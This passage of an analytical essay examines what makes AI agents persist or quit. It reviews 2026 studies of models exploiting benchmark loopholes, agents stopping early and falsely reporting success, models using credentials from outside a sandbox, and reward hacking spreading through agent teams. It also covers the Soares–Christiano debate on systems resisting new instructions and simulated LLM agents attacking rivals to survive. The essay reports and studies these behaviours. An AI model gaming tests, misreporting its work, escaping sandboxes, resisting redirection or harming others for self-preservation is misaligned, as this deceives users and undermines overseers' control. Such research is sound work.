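*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that newer models find more loopholes, and also the clearest exception. The researchers examined 3,810 runs in which a model had passed a test, and judged whether it had passed legitimately. On the software-repair benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, the most common exploit was to look up the official solution in the project's stored history.

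For a fair comparison, these figures include only tasks that all the models being compared had passed. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 24% of 49 tasks, and the later Claude Fable 5 exploited 73%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 exploited 2% of 104 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 68%. The newer models were also exploiting new loopholes, not just using the old ones more often. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 70 tasks that GPT-5.1 had passed without exploiting, and the reverse was true of only one task.

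The rate dropped with the next models, to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Lower ability is an unlikely explanation, because these models hadn't become worse at looking things up. Only a little of the drop comes from the new models failing tasks they could no longer exploit, which removes those tasks from the count. Of the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, Fable 5 exploited 24 and Fable 5.1 exploited 4.

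The drop could reflect a change in training or a change in access, because Luo and colleagues hadn't ensured that every model could reach the stored history or the internet. If GPT-6 Astra couldn't reach the official solutions, its zero doesn't show whether it would have used them. Both models still had access in some cases, since across the study's five benchmarks Fable 5.1 exploited the stored history seven times and GPT-6 Astra once. Their predecessors did so 33 and 84 times, respectively.

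Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found in *SpecBench* that stronger models did better throughout. The researchers asked agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small file reader to an operating system. The tests the agents could see checked each feature separately, while a hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but the weaker ones failed many more of the hidden tests.

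Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between the two scores as exploitation, which seems too broad. One agent wrote 2,900 lines of code that memorized the test inputs, which clearly exploits a loophole. But a gap can also appear because an agent tried to build a database and couldn't make the parts work together. The gap therefore includes both exploitation and ordinary failure, and ordinary failure becomes rarer as models improve. The study is better evidence that weak models can do well on visible tests than that strong models are more honest.

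### When the honest route gets harder

Greater ability also makes a task easier to solve honestly, so a model has less to gain from looking for a loophole. Three of the 2026 studies varied how hard the task was to solve honestly.

Thaman made harder versions of his tasks, with more data and tighter limits, but left the loopholes unchanged. An honest solution typically took 23 actions instead of 12. All 13 models exploited loopholes more often in the harder versions. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Opus 4.5, which had never exploited the standard tasks, exploited 1.2% of the harder ones. Chance could explain such a small change in one model, but it is unlikely to explain an increase in all 13. Roth and colleagues made three puzzles progressively harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and most models exploited loopholes more often with each increase in difficulty.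 In the tests by Prasad and colleagues, exploitation fell from 71% to 48% when the agents had a thousand times more data, which made it easier to find an honest pattern, though one of the three tasks didn't follow this trend.

This helps explain why rates of loophole exploitation don't simply rise with ability. A more capable model can find more loopholes, but it also needs them for fewer tasks. If developers then give it harder tasks, as they usually do, it needs them again. For example, Stockfish was so strong that even very capable models had almost no honest way to beat it.

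It also means that, for someone trying to stop a system, loopholes count as part of its reach. Blocking the honest route made all of Thaman's models more likely to take another route. But for most of them the increase was a few percentage points, so the usual response to a harder task was still to attempt it honestly or to fail.

### Persistence in these experiments

Using a loophole often means doing less work, so a high exploitation rate does not necessarily show stubbornness. In one of Thaman's tasks, o3 had to search a large log for certain records. An honest solution took about eight steps, but the model found a file that already listed the records and finished in two. It gave up early on the task its user had in mind, but if the objective was the score, it had already reached it and had nothing left to persist at.

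A low exploitation rate can also come from low effort. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate in the tests by Prasad and colleagues, at 21%, but it didn't record any experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. Among the runs where it recorded at least one, the rate was 47%. An agent that hardly tries will look honest by this measure, even if it would have taken the shortcut had it worked longer.

Roth and colleagues came closer to observing persistence when they let three models play ten games of Wordle in a row and remember the earlier ones. The models often played several games before they first used the hidden solution, but once a model had used it, it almost always did so again. Repeating a method that works is different from continuing after failure, though. The boat agent also repeated a method that worked, since each lap of its circle gave it more points.

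In most of these experiments, the researchers decided how long the effort lasted. Thaman stopped every task after 15 minutes, and Gao and colleagues chose how many answers to compare. When Zhao and colleagues let their agents take more steps, the gap between visible and hidden tests remained, and the worst cases often got worse. To find out how long a model would continue by itself, an experimenter would need a task with no honest solution and no loophole, and enough time for the model to stop before the limit.

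## What decides when a system stops trying

On a task with no solution, a system either gives up or continues until something external stops it. Its skill at searching has some influence on which happens. The resources that effort takes, the settings a designer chose and the habits the system learned in training also matter, and these can differ between two equally skilled systems.

### When another attempt is worth its cost

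One simple rule compares what the next attempt is likely to achieve with what it costs:

try again while *p* × *V* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the next attempt succeeds, *V* is the value of reaching the goal, and *c* is the value the system gives up to make an attempt, in the same units as *V*. Suppose *V* is 100, the first attempt has a 32% chance of success, and the chance halves after each failure because the system tries its best ideas first.

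| Attempt | Chance of success (*p*) | What the attempt is worth (*p* × *V*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32 |
| 2 | 16% | 16 |
| 5 | 2% | 2 |
| 6 | 1% | 1 |
| 12 | 0.016% | 0.016 |
| 13 | 0.008% | 0.008 |

If each attempt lowers the system's payoff by 1, the system makes 5 attempts, because a sixth would be worth no more than 1. If each lowers it by 0.01, the system makes 12. If attempts don't lower the payoff at all, it never stops, because the chance of success keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

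The system has the same ideas in the same order in all three cases, so ability can't explain the difference. The extra attempts also add very little to the overall chance of success, which is 50.6% with five attempts, 51.5% with twelve, and still only about 51.5% with no limit. No system could be more persistent than the one that loses nothing by trying again, yet it fails nearly half the time because it runs out of good ideas.

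Ability affects persistence through *p*, which falls less with each failure when a system has many different ideas. If *p* fell by a fifth each time instead of a half, the system would make 16 attempts at a cost of 1 each, where the first system made 5. But ability can also make a system stop sooner. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that nobody can construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Mathematicians who understood the proof had a conclusive reason to stop looking for a construction, while some amateurs who couldn't follow it kept looking.

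Caring about the outcome could enter the rule through *V*. Boden and others who connect effort with concern are right that a system with a higher *V* will try for longer, although in this example doubling *V* adds only one attempt, as does halving the cost. But *V* doesn't have to be a feeling, because a programmer can set it to a large number.

A system following this rule considers only the next attempt, so it sometimes gives up on things that are worth finishing. Suppose a safe has 1,000 possible combinations and opening it is worth $100. The first attempt has a one in a thousand chance of working, so it is worth $0.10. If each attempt costs $0.15, the system won't start. But a system that works through the combinations without repeating any is certain to open the safe, and on average this takes about 500 attempts and costs about $75. A system that can plan the whole search will therefore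 persist where one that looks only a single step ahead would not, which is one way that skill at planning produces persistence.

Few real systems calculate any of this. The download script has no variable for the resources an attempt uses, and a fox digging for a vole does not multiply probabilities. A language model learns in training to stop in some circumstances and continue in others, without necessarily estimating what another attempt is worth. The rule still helps describe what would make such systems stop earlier or later.

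### How a life to maintain affects persistence

Effort uses up a living thing's energy, risks injury and takes time that it could have spent eating or resting. All of these count towards *c*, which rises as the creature's reserves run down. Suppose someone is repairing an old radio for fun, with the same chances of success as in the table. When she is rested, *c* is 1 for each attempt and she makes five. When she is hungry and tired, *c* is 5 and she makes three. She knows as much about radios as before, but she quits earlier because her body needs food and rest.

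Hunger has the opposite effect when the goal is food. If finding food is worth 10,000 to her because she is starving, and each attempt still costs 5, she will make ten attempts. Having to stay alive can therefore make an organism more persistent in pursuits its life depends on and less persistent in everything else. Enactivists can reasonably claim the first effect as support for their view. But most of the tasks people give to machines are more like the radio than the search for food, and the organism has more reasons to quit those tasks.

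Machines also use energy, but as with the download script, this doesn't affect when they stop unless somebody includes energy use in their objective or sets a limit.

Nonliving systems can also have better uses for their time. If a program has several jobs waiting, time spent on one is time it can't spend on the others, and a designer can make it take that into account. It will then drop a difficult job when an easier one of equal value comes along.

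### Agents whose persistence was a setting

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) treated persistence as a design choice. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by filling holes. Holes appear and disappear, so one may vanish while the agent is on its way to it. The agent has to divide its time between carrying out its plan and checking whether the plan is still good.

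The experimenters could make the agent cautious, reconsidering its plan at every opportunity, or bold, finishing each plan before considering another. The best setting depended on how fast the world changed. Bold agents did well when it changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. Caution became more useful when the world changed quickly, since a bold agent would often continue toward a hole that no longer existed.

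In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Martha Pollack, one of the computer scientists who created Tileworld, ran a richer version of the experiment. She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 speeds of change, with 51 trials of each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks of the simulation's clock. Her most committed agent scored higher on average than her least committed one at every speed, although the difference was too small to be sure of in the slowest and fastest worlds.

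As the world sped up, the advantage of commitment grew, peaked and then shrank. Pollack explains this by two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has time to think about them, so ignoring them saves little. In a faster world, the agent saves more time by ignoring new options but also misses more opportunities. Beyond a certain point, making the agent more committed did not improve its score.

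Unlike the bold agents of Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack's committed agents never did worse on average than the least committed ones, possibly because they could still respond to some new options. They ignored any option that conflicted with their current plan unless it looked important enough to trigger an override that the designer had defined in advance.

These experiments changed how long an agent stuck to a plan without changing where its goals came from. The agents gave up on particular holes but never stopped pursuing points. An agent that quickly abandons a vanished hole may score more than one that keeps walking toward it, so someone who wanted to keep the agents' scores down might find the first agent harder to stop. To say how persistent a system is, we have to specify which of its objectives we mean.

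Pollack's agents also had a need similar to hunger. They had to refuel at a gas station, and they burned fuel faster when they carried more tiles. An agent running low had a reason to break off a delivery. But the reported experiments varied the agents' commitment and how fast the world changed, and did not isolate the effect of fuel.

### Whether ability and persistence arrive together

Nate Soares argued in 2023 that designers are unlikely to be able to choose a machine's persistence separately from its ability if it can complete long and difficult tasks. Such a machine may be more stubborn than they want. His argument is that the world is too large and unpredictable for a planner to write down in advance what to do in every case. If each of 20 steps in a project can turn out in three ways, a complete plan needs about 3.5 billion branches. Something therefore has to keep working out what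 to do as the results come in.

The system also has to keep aiming at the same result. If it switched targets after every setback, it would seldom reach its original one. Soares calls this persistence "wanting", whatever the system feels, and considers its connection with long tasks almost a tautology.

MIRI similarly holds that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour. As evidence, it points to OpenAI's o1, which did more long-term thinking than earlier language models and acted more tenaciously. This is weak evidence, because o1 differed from those models in its training as well as its ability.

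Long tasks favour persistent agents. Suppose a task contains 50 obstacles, and an agent can get round all of them but has a 10% chance of giving up at each. It will finish about 0.5% of the time. If the chance of giving up is 1%, it will finish about 60% of the time. A developer who keeps the agents that finish will therefore end up mostly with agents that rarely quit.

However, this argument is about what a developer selects for, and it doesn't make persistence part of ability. An agent that quits at one obstacle in ten has the same skill at each obstacle as one that quits at one in a hundred. *Learning to Want*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, makes persistence and ability look more closely connected by including focus and drive in its definition of what it means for an AI to want something. Under that definition, an agent that can do everything the task requires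 but loses interest halfway does not fully want the result, so wanting requires persistence.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that the argument used "want" in two senses. A language model asked to achieve a result will propose ways of achieving it and suggest others if those fail. If that is all wanting means, people can change what the system wants by asking for something else. The usual arguments about dangerous AI need a stronger sense, in which people can't control what the system wants or can't find out by testing it, and skill at long tasks is not enough to show that a system wants things in that sense.

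A navigation device has the combination Christiano describes. It will look for another route to the hospital however many roads are closed, but if the driver enters the airport instead, it immediately stops routing to the hospital. Its persistence does not make it resist a new address. Similarly, a machine could work on a task for months and still have the kind of conditional goal Boudry recommends, which ends as soon as the user says so.

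MIRI expects this to change in systems that are smarter than people. Switching to a new goal will usually score badly by the goal a system already has, so a capable system would try to prevent the switch, just as it gets round any other obstacle. The navigation device doesn't do this because its map contains only roads, with no information about drivers changing their minds. A language model knows a great deal about people and instructions, so its user could not rely on the same kind of ignorance for protection.

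The disagreement is thus about how the system treats a new instruction. If its objective is to do whatever its user currently wants, the instruction changes which actions score well and resisting would be a mistake, whereas if its objective is to finish a particular project, the instruction is an obstacle to finishing. Both systems might be equally good at finding ways to reach their objectives and equally unwilling to quit when one fails. Christiano is right that skill at long tasks doesn't determine which kind of system a developer has built, but this doesn't guarantee that developers will build the kind that accepts instructions.

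Soares expected the objective to differ from the one the developers had in mind. He compared AI training with human evolution, which produced people who want good meals and admiring friends, and who then invented birth control. Christiano thought a system that earns high reward in many different situations would probably want reward itself or something closely connected with it. He expected this tendency to grow with general competence, not specifically with skill at long tasks. If he is right, a new request will reliably redirect the system only while following requests is a good way to earn reward.

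Another participant in the exchange suggested that the persistence could belong to a larger arrangement. A manager with a long-term aim can direct an employee who never thinks beyond the current job. Similarly, a simple program can give a language model its next task whenever the model finishes or quits. The arrangement might pursue a project for six months even if no single run of the model lasts more than an hour. Stopping the program that hands out the tasks would be enough to stop the arrangement.

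The same participant described a form of training that might keep an agent's aims short-term. A person would review each hour of the agent's work and rate how well it seemed to serve a six-month project. The agent might then learn to produce work that looks good to the reviewer without ever acquiring a goal that is six months away. The agent would probably be less effective whenever the reviewer misjudged what the project needed, and nobody in the exchange could say by how much. The participant also accepted that heavy use of reinforcement learning could weaken people's control over what such systems pursue.

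### What predicts success on long tasks

The best predictor of success at software repairs in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* was a test of adaptability based on developmental psychology. The paper starts from the idea that if long tasks require persistence, measuring persistence should help predict who completes them.

The correlation of 0.95 means that differences in adaptability could statistically account for about 90% of the variation in the models' repair scores, which leaves very little for persistence to explain separately. Perhaps the models hardly differed in persistence, or perhaps the more adaptable ones were also more persistent, as Soares would expect. A correlation with one benchmark can't distinguish these possibilities.

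One of the study's tests takes only about ten steps, yet it correlated strongly with many evaluations that take hundreds. An agent has few opportunities to give up in ten steps, so the test probably measures a more general ability than persistence. The study's predictions had large error bars, and its results are preliminary. They support the view that capable models do better on long tasks but provide little evidence about whether those models keep trying for longer.

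A later benchmark, *Multi-step SWE* (2026), observed agents when they stopped. It gave nine leading models four attempts at each of 69 software projects. Each project had 5 to 15 steps that had to build on the agent's own earlier code. The models often passed individual steps but rarely completed a whole project.

This could result from accumulated errors as well as from giving up. An agent with an 80% chance of getting each step right will complete ten steps in a row only 11% of the time, even if it never quits. But the agents that failed often stopped early and reported success, having checked their work only against their own expectations of what it should do.

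Such an agent stops because it believes it has finished, not because it has decided that the task is too difficult. If it were better at checking its own work, it would continue for longer, with no change in how much it values the result or how strongly it avoids effort. The thermostat with the stuck thermometer has the opposite problem, since its false reading prevents it from ever registering success. In both cases, when the system stops depends on what it takes to be the state of the world.

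### Persistence and limits in recent models

A language model working as an agent runs inside a harness, software that gives it tools and manages its work, and receives standing instructions called a system prompt. Developers can change either without changing the model. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that the models that had rarely given up on its security tests also went out of bounds more often when tasks were harder and when they reasoned more. It also reported that, in preliminary experiments, this could happen less than a hundredth as often with the harness and system prompt from its products.

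Changing a model's instructions and surrounding software would not normally remove its knowledge of how to do something, so a loss of ability is unlikely to explain a hundredfold drop. But the finding concerns which methods the models used, and it doesn't show that they gave up sooner. A model can stay within bounds and still work on an impossible task until its time runs out.

Anthropic's Claude models also show large differences that ability does not explain. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5.

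The later models are at least as capable. Mythos 5.2 is better at finding security flaws, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity evaluation that Anthropic reports in the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.1 in turn matches or exceeds Mythos 5, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 is therefore at least as able as Mythos 5 at this kind of work, but it went outside the sandbox about a twelfth as often.

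The drop must have come from something other than a loss of ability. Training is the obvious candidate, since a developer can reward a model for stopping at a boundary or for reporting that it is stuck. Such a habit works as a stopping rule for someone who wants to contain the system. When every route inside the sandbox fails, the model stops or asks for help, even though it may be able to find a route outside.

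Models may also behave better because they suspect that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), forum user cheema discusses a separate set of Anthropic audits, which used tools for examining a model's internal workings. Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of its transcripts, and Opus 5.5 did so in 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour. Some of the improvement in the sandbox tests might therefore disappear in ordinary use, and nobody outside the company can tell how much.

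### One sentence and a teammate's example

The comparison between Claude models leaves room for doubt because the models differ in many ways. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the model the same and changing what it reads. Its 17 experiments used 20,111 agents running on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and accept the failure, or report the fault.

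When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% broke the rule. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of one another's submissions, and 33% broke it in the first round, when the record was still empty. In further tests, Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

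The sentence may have changed what the agents regarded as a finished job, since it contained no method for passing the test and could not have made them better programmers. An agent whose task is to write correct code can stop once the code is right, even if one test still fails, but an agent whose task is to get the code accepted has a reason to keep working on that test. Vaid's own explanation is that acceptance acts as permission, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning. Both explanations may be partly true.

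A teammate's example had an even larger effect. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat in the record with the label "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These agents did learn a method from the record, which showed them code that passed. But among agents working alone, seeing a working cheat that wasn't attributed to anyone raised the number that cheated only from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, so learning the method probably explains only part of the effect.

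Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. A warning from an honest agent was more effective. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two.

Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the latest code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, 30% of the agents were cheating. The figure was 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not always last.

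When agents could see that six honest teammates had failed the test, 14% of them cheated, even though no cheat was visible. None cheated when the record of teammates' attempts was empty. The failures were evidence that an honest attempt had almost no chance of passing. An agent in this position can either give up on passing or break the rule against cheating and look for another route, and most still followed the rule.

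Models responded very differently to the same record. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It clearly understood the problem, so its honesty was not due to an inability to cheat. However, most of the other experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid also notes that in another group's study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

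The experiments measured whether agents broke a rule, not how long they would have worked before giving up. They are still relevant to stopping, because an honest agent in this situation has to accept that one test will never pass and stop there. A sentence, a label or a warning changed whether agents did this, while their ability stayed the same.

### What ability leaves unexplained

Suppose a company asks an agent to find a missing contract among ten million files. Someone could use the agent's ability to estimate how likely it is to find the contract if it is there, but not to predict what it will do if somebody shredded the contract years ago. The agent might report after an hour that the contract is probably gone, keep searching until the budget runs out, or hand over a similar document and report success.

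To predict which of these will happen, the company would need to know whether the agent's objective penalizes continued searching, what the agent accepts as proof that it has finished, what it learned in training to do when every method fails, and whether it stops when an employee calls off the search. More ability would help the agent judge when the search is hopeless, but the agent may still have no reason to stop if its objective doesn't penalize continued searching.

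A stake in survival can't explain these differences among machines either, because none of the machines has a life to maintain. A system may acquire such a stake and become more persistent, as a starving person does in looking for food. But many of the causes that make one machine quit and another continue are ordinary features of their objectives, instructions and training, and a developer can change these without making a machine any more alive.

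## Experiments that change where a goal comes from

To test whether a goal's origin affects tenacity, an experimenter would ideally take two systems with the same abilities, give them the same goal from different sources, and put the same obstacles in front of both. The closest experiments either vary who sets a person's goal or give a machine something it has to maintain.

### Assigned goals with and without a reason

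In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people do better when they help to set their own goals. It had made little difference in Latham's experiments but had mattered in Erez's. They designed new experiments together to settle the dispute, with Edwin Locke as mediator. According to *It was science at its best*, a column from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, this seems to have been the first published collaboration of its kind in psychology.

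Latham and Erez began by looking for differences between their methods. Erez's participants discussed their goals in groups of five or six, and half of them had set their own goals before she gave them new ones. She worked in Israel, while Latham worked in the United States and Canada, often with people doing real jobs. They also gave instructions differently, which they hadn't realized from reading each other's articles. When Latham assigned a goal, he thanked people for taking part, told them which company had asked for the work and described the goal as difficult but attainable. Erez told people what score to reach and how many minutes they had.

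Latham, Erez and Locke ran four experiments at the University of Washington and the University of Maryland. People who were assigned a goal in Latham's way, which he called "tell and sell", were as committed to it and performed as well as people who had helped to set theirs. The researchers concluded that the earlier disagreement arose mainly because Erez had assigned goals with very brief instructions and no explanation, which made assigned goals look weak in her experiments.

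The experimenter chose the goal under both kinds of instruction, so having a goal set by someone else was not enough to make people try less hard. But Latham's wording was friendlier as well as more informative, and the friendliness may explain part of the difference. The experiments also measure effort better than persistence, because participants with a fixed time limit have little opportunity to show when they would have quit.

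Some other factors, such as how difficult the goal was and whether people had set personal goals beforehand, affected commitment but not performance. So how committed people feel is an unreliable guide to what they will achieve.

### Goals that people feel are their own

Sheldon and Elliot (1999), in *Goal Striving, Need Satisfaction, and Longitudinal Well-Being*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that people put more sustained effort into "self-concordant" goals, those that fitted their interests and values, and were more likely to attain them as a result.

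Sheldon and Elliot followed one sample of 169 American students for three months. *Correlational findings*, from the World Database of Happiness, describes how they measured self-concordance. Each student listed ten things they were typically trying to do in daily life and rated four possible reasons for pursuing each one. The score rose with ratings for enjoyment and for believing in the goal's importance, and fell with ratings for guilt and for pressure from other people or the situation. In another sample, 73 students did the same for three goals each. Sheldon and Elliot's model fitted three sets of data, and the pattern didn't depend on how capable people felt or whether they had planned when and where to act.

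The students wrote all of these lists themselves, so the study compares goals that people embrace with goals they feel pushed into, rather than comparing goals by who set them. A student may take chemistry because her parents insist and then come to love it, which makes the goal both assigned and self-concordant. Latham's instructions may have worked similarly, by persuading people that an assigned goal was worth reaching. The two studies are therefore compatible.

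Sheldon and Elliot's result is also a correlation. A student who has always been good at running may, because of her talent, both regard a race as her own goal and train harder for it. The students rated their reasons at the start of the semester, so later success can't explain the ratings, but earlier success might. The students also reported their own effort, and people may overestimate how hard they work at things they value.

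*Goal striving, coping, and well-being* found a similar pattern over a sports season. Among 97 British athletes, those whose motives were more self-chosen at the start of the season reported more effort halfway through, and that effort predicted whether they reached their goals. Self-chosen motives were also associated with tackling difficulties directly, whereas motives based on pressure were associated with disengaging from them. How athletes responded to difficulties is closer to a measure of persistence, since disengaging is an early stage of giving up.

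### Enjoyment, rewards and stopping

Larger reviews show how strong the connection is. They mostly measure intrinsic motivation, which means doing a task for its own sake, usually because it is enjoyable. This differs from intrinsic purpose, since a person can enjoy crossword puzzles without depending on them to stay alive.

Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, combined 183 samples totalling 212,468 people from schools, workplaces and physical activities. The correlation between intrinsic motivation and performance was 0.26 after correction for measurement error, so differences in motivation could account for about 7% of the variation in performance. One sample of 110,991 people makes up more than half the total, and its correlation was 0.21. Good, Hughes and colleagues (2022) combined 127 studies of salespeople,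 whose work involves a lot of rejection, and found a slightly higher correlation of 0.298. They also found that performance was more closely associated with intrinsic motivation than with extrinsic motivation.

By themselves, these correlations are weak evidence about persistence, because performance also depends on ability. But Cerasoli and colleagues looked at quality and quantity separately, and found that intrinsic motivation had a correlation of 0.35 with the quality of people's work and 0.26 with its quantity. For tasks such as assembling boxes, where quantity depends largely on persistence, incentives such as pay predicted quantity better than intrinsic motivation did. This is evidence against the idea that goals from outside produce only feeble effort.

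Experiments measure persistence more directly when they leave people free to stop. In a typical experiment, some participants receive a reward for working on a puzzle and others don't. The experimenter then ends the official session and records how long each person chooses to continue. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* combined 128 studies and found that rewards shortened this time by 0.40 standard deviations when they were for taking part, 0.36 when they were for finishing and 0.28 when they were for doing well. If the times follow a bell curve, the typical person rewarded for taking part stopped sooner than about 66% of unrewarded participants.

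The reward didn't make anyone worse at puzzles. People probably came to see it as their reason for working, so they had less reason to continue once it ended. So people's reason for pursuing a goal can affect how long they persist without affecting their ability. Machines needn't respond the same way, since o3 exploited loopholes in METR's tests without any reward for its scores.

None of these studies can show what a system without needs would do, because all the participants were alive and so had needs. Latham's experimenter could appeal to a participant's pride, curiosity or wish to be helpful. An enactivist can reasonably argue that the assigned goal drew its force from these existing concerns, as the soldier's errand did. Someone who attributes tenacity to optimization power can point out that the participants had the same abilities whoever set the goal. Both sides can explain the result,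 so it doesn't favour either.

### Simulated robots with limits to respect

Although experimenters can't take away a person's needs, they can give a machine something that resembles a need. Ezequiel Di Paolo did this with simulated robots in 2000, five years before he added adaptivity to the enactivist account of purpose.

He drew on the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, whose *Design for a Brain* appeared in 1952. Ashby began with what he called essential variables, such as body temperature and blood sugar, which an organism must keep within certain limits to survive. He described a system with two feedback loops. The first produces ordinary behaviour, and the second changes the settings that govern that behaviour, but only when an essential variable leaves its limits. If the new settings don't bring the variable back, the system changes them again. Someone in an unfamiliar shower does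 much the same, turning the taps different ways until the water stops scalding.

In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, Di Paolo treated the activity of individual neurons as the essential variables. Each robot had a small neural network that steered it toward a series of lights. When a neuron became too active or not active enough, its connections began to change. An evolutionary algorithm selected robots that reached the lights and kept their neurons' activity within limits.

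Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right vision, which none of them had faced during evolution. They could no longer find the lights. In most cases this also pushed their neurons out of bounds, so the connections between the neurons started to change. After a long period of failure, the robots learned to approach the lights again. They also eventually recovered when he made radical changes to the strength of their sensors and motors.

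This is the best evidence so far that something like self-maintenance can extend a system's reach. Unlike the thermostat with the stuck thermometer, these robots had an internal sign that something was wrong. They could adapt by changing their connections until the neurons settled down, without having to identify their inverted vision as the cause.

But a search found the new connections, and the neurons' limits only started and ended that search. Another signal could have done the same, so a robot that changed its connections whenever it failed to get closer to a light would probably recover too, even if its neurons had no limits.

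The limits were also useful only because evolution had linked them to the task. Keeping a neuron's activity within bounds does not in itself require the robot to face a light. In the minority of cases where the neurons stayed within bounds after the swap, the robot could no longer find the lights, but nothing inside it triggered a change, so it could drive the wrong way indefinitely.

### Language models that can die in a simulation

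Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents run by language models in a simulation where they needed energy to stay alive. The simulation was based on Sugarscape, a model from the 1990s in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. Each agent spent two units of energy to move and one to stay still, and gained 50 by stepping onto an energy source. The prompt explained that an agent without energy would die and disappear from the world, but it didn't tell the agents to try to survive.

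In one experiment, Masumori and Ikegami instructed agents to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. Some agents had a safe route. Others received a warning that they would have to cross a poisoned area and would die soon after stepping on it.

| Model | Complied, safe route | Complied, poisoned route | Average progress north, safe route | Average progress north, poisoned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
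| GPT-4o | 100% | 33.3% | 14.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33.3% | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 14.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33.3% | 14.0 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 12.7 | 6.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33.3% | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 14.0 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83.3% | 13.8 | 6.2 |

Average compliance across the eight models fell from 94% to 65%. GPT-4o made an average of 11 hesitant moves when there was poison and none when there wasn't. But GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time despite the threat of death. These models are old, and current ones may behave differently.

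The percentages are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests each model had only about six trials per route. If the poison made no difference, a drop from six out of six to two out of six would happen about 6% of the time. But three models had exactly this drop, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

A more serious problem is that the poison may have made the task impossible. The treasure was in the same place on both routes, but the models that always complied advanced about 14 squares on the safe route and fewer than 7 on the poisoned one, which suggests that they died before reaching the treasure. If so, even an agent that wanted only the treasure would have had no reason to enter the poison. Turning back might therefore show either a survival instinct or an understanding that the task was hopeless. An experimenter could tell these apart by having the poison act only after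 the agent has collected the treasure.

The experiment also didn't compare agents that had to keep themselves alive with agents that didn't. The simulation's rules about energy and death applied to every agent, though the threat of death differed between the two routes. To isolate the effect of having something at stake, researchers would have to give the same model the same task with and without those rules.

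Masumori and Ikegami also placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. Either agent could kill the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials. When they added one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game, the rate fell to 16.7%. The same sentence reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 50% to zero but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 50%. The other five models never attacked.

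GPT-4o became less aggressive when it was told the situation was a game. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its attacks may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct, but the drop seems better evidence that GPT-4o was responding to how they described the situation. The energy rules were the same whether or not GPT-4o was told it was a game, and a starving animal would be just as hungry if its situation were called a game. Masumori and Ikegami also propose that models pick up survival-oriented reasoning from human writing, which would explain why the description matters so much.

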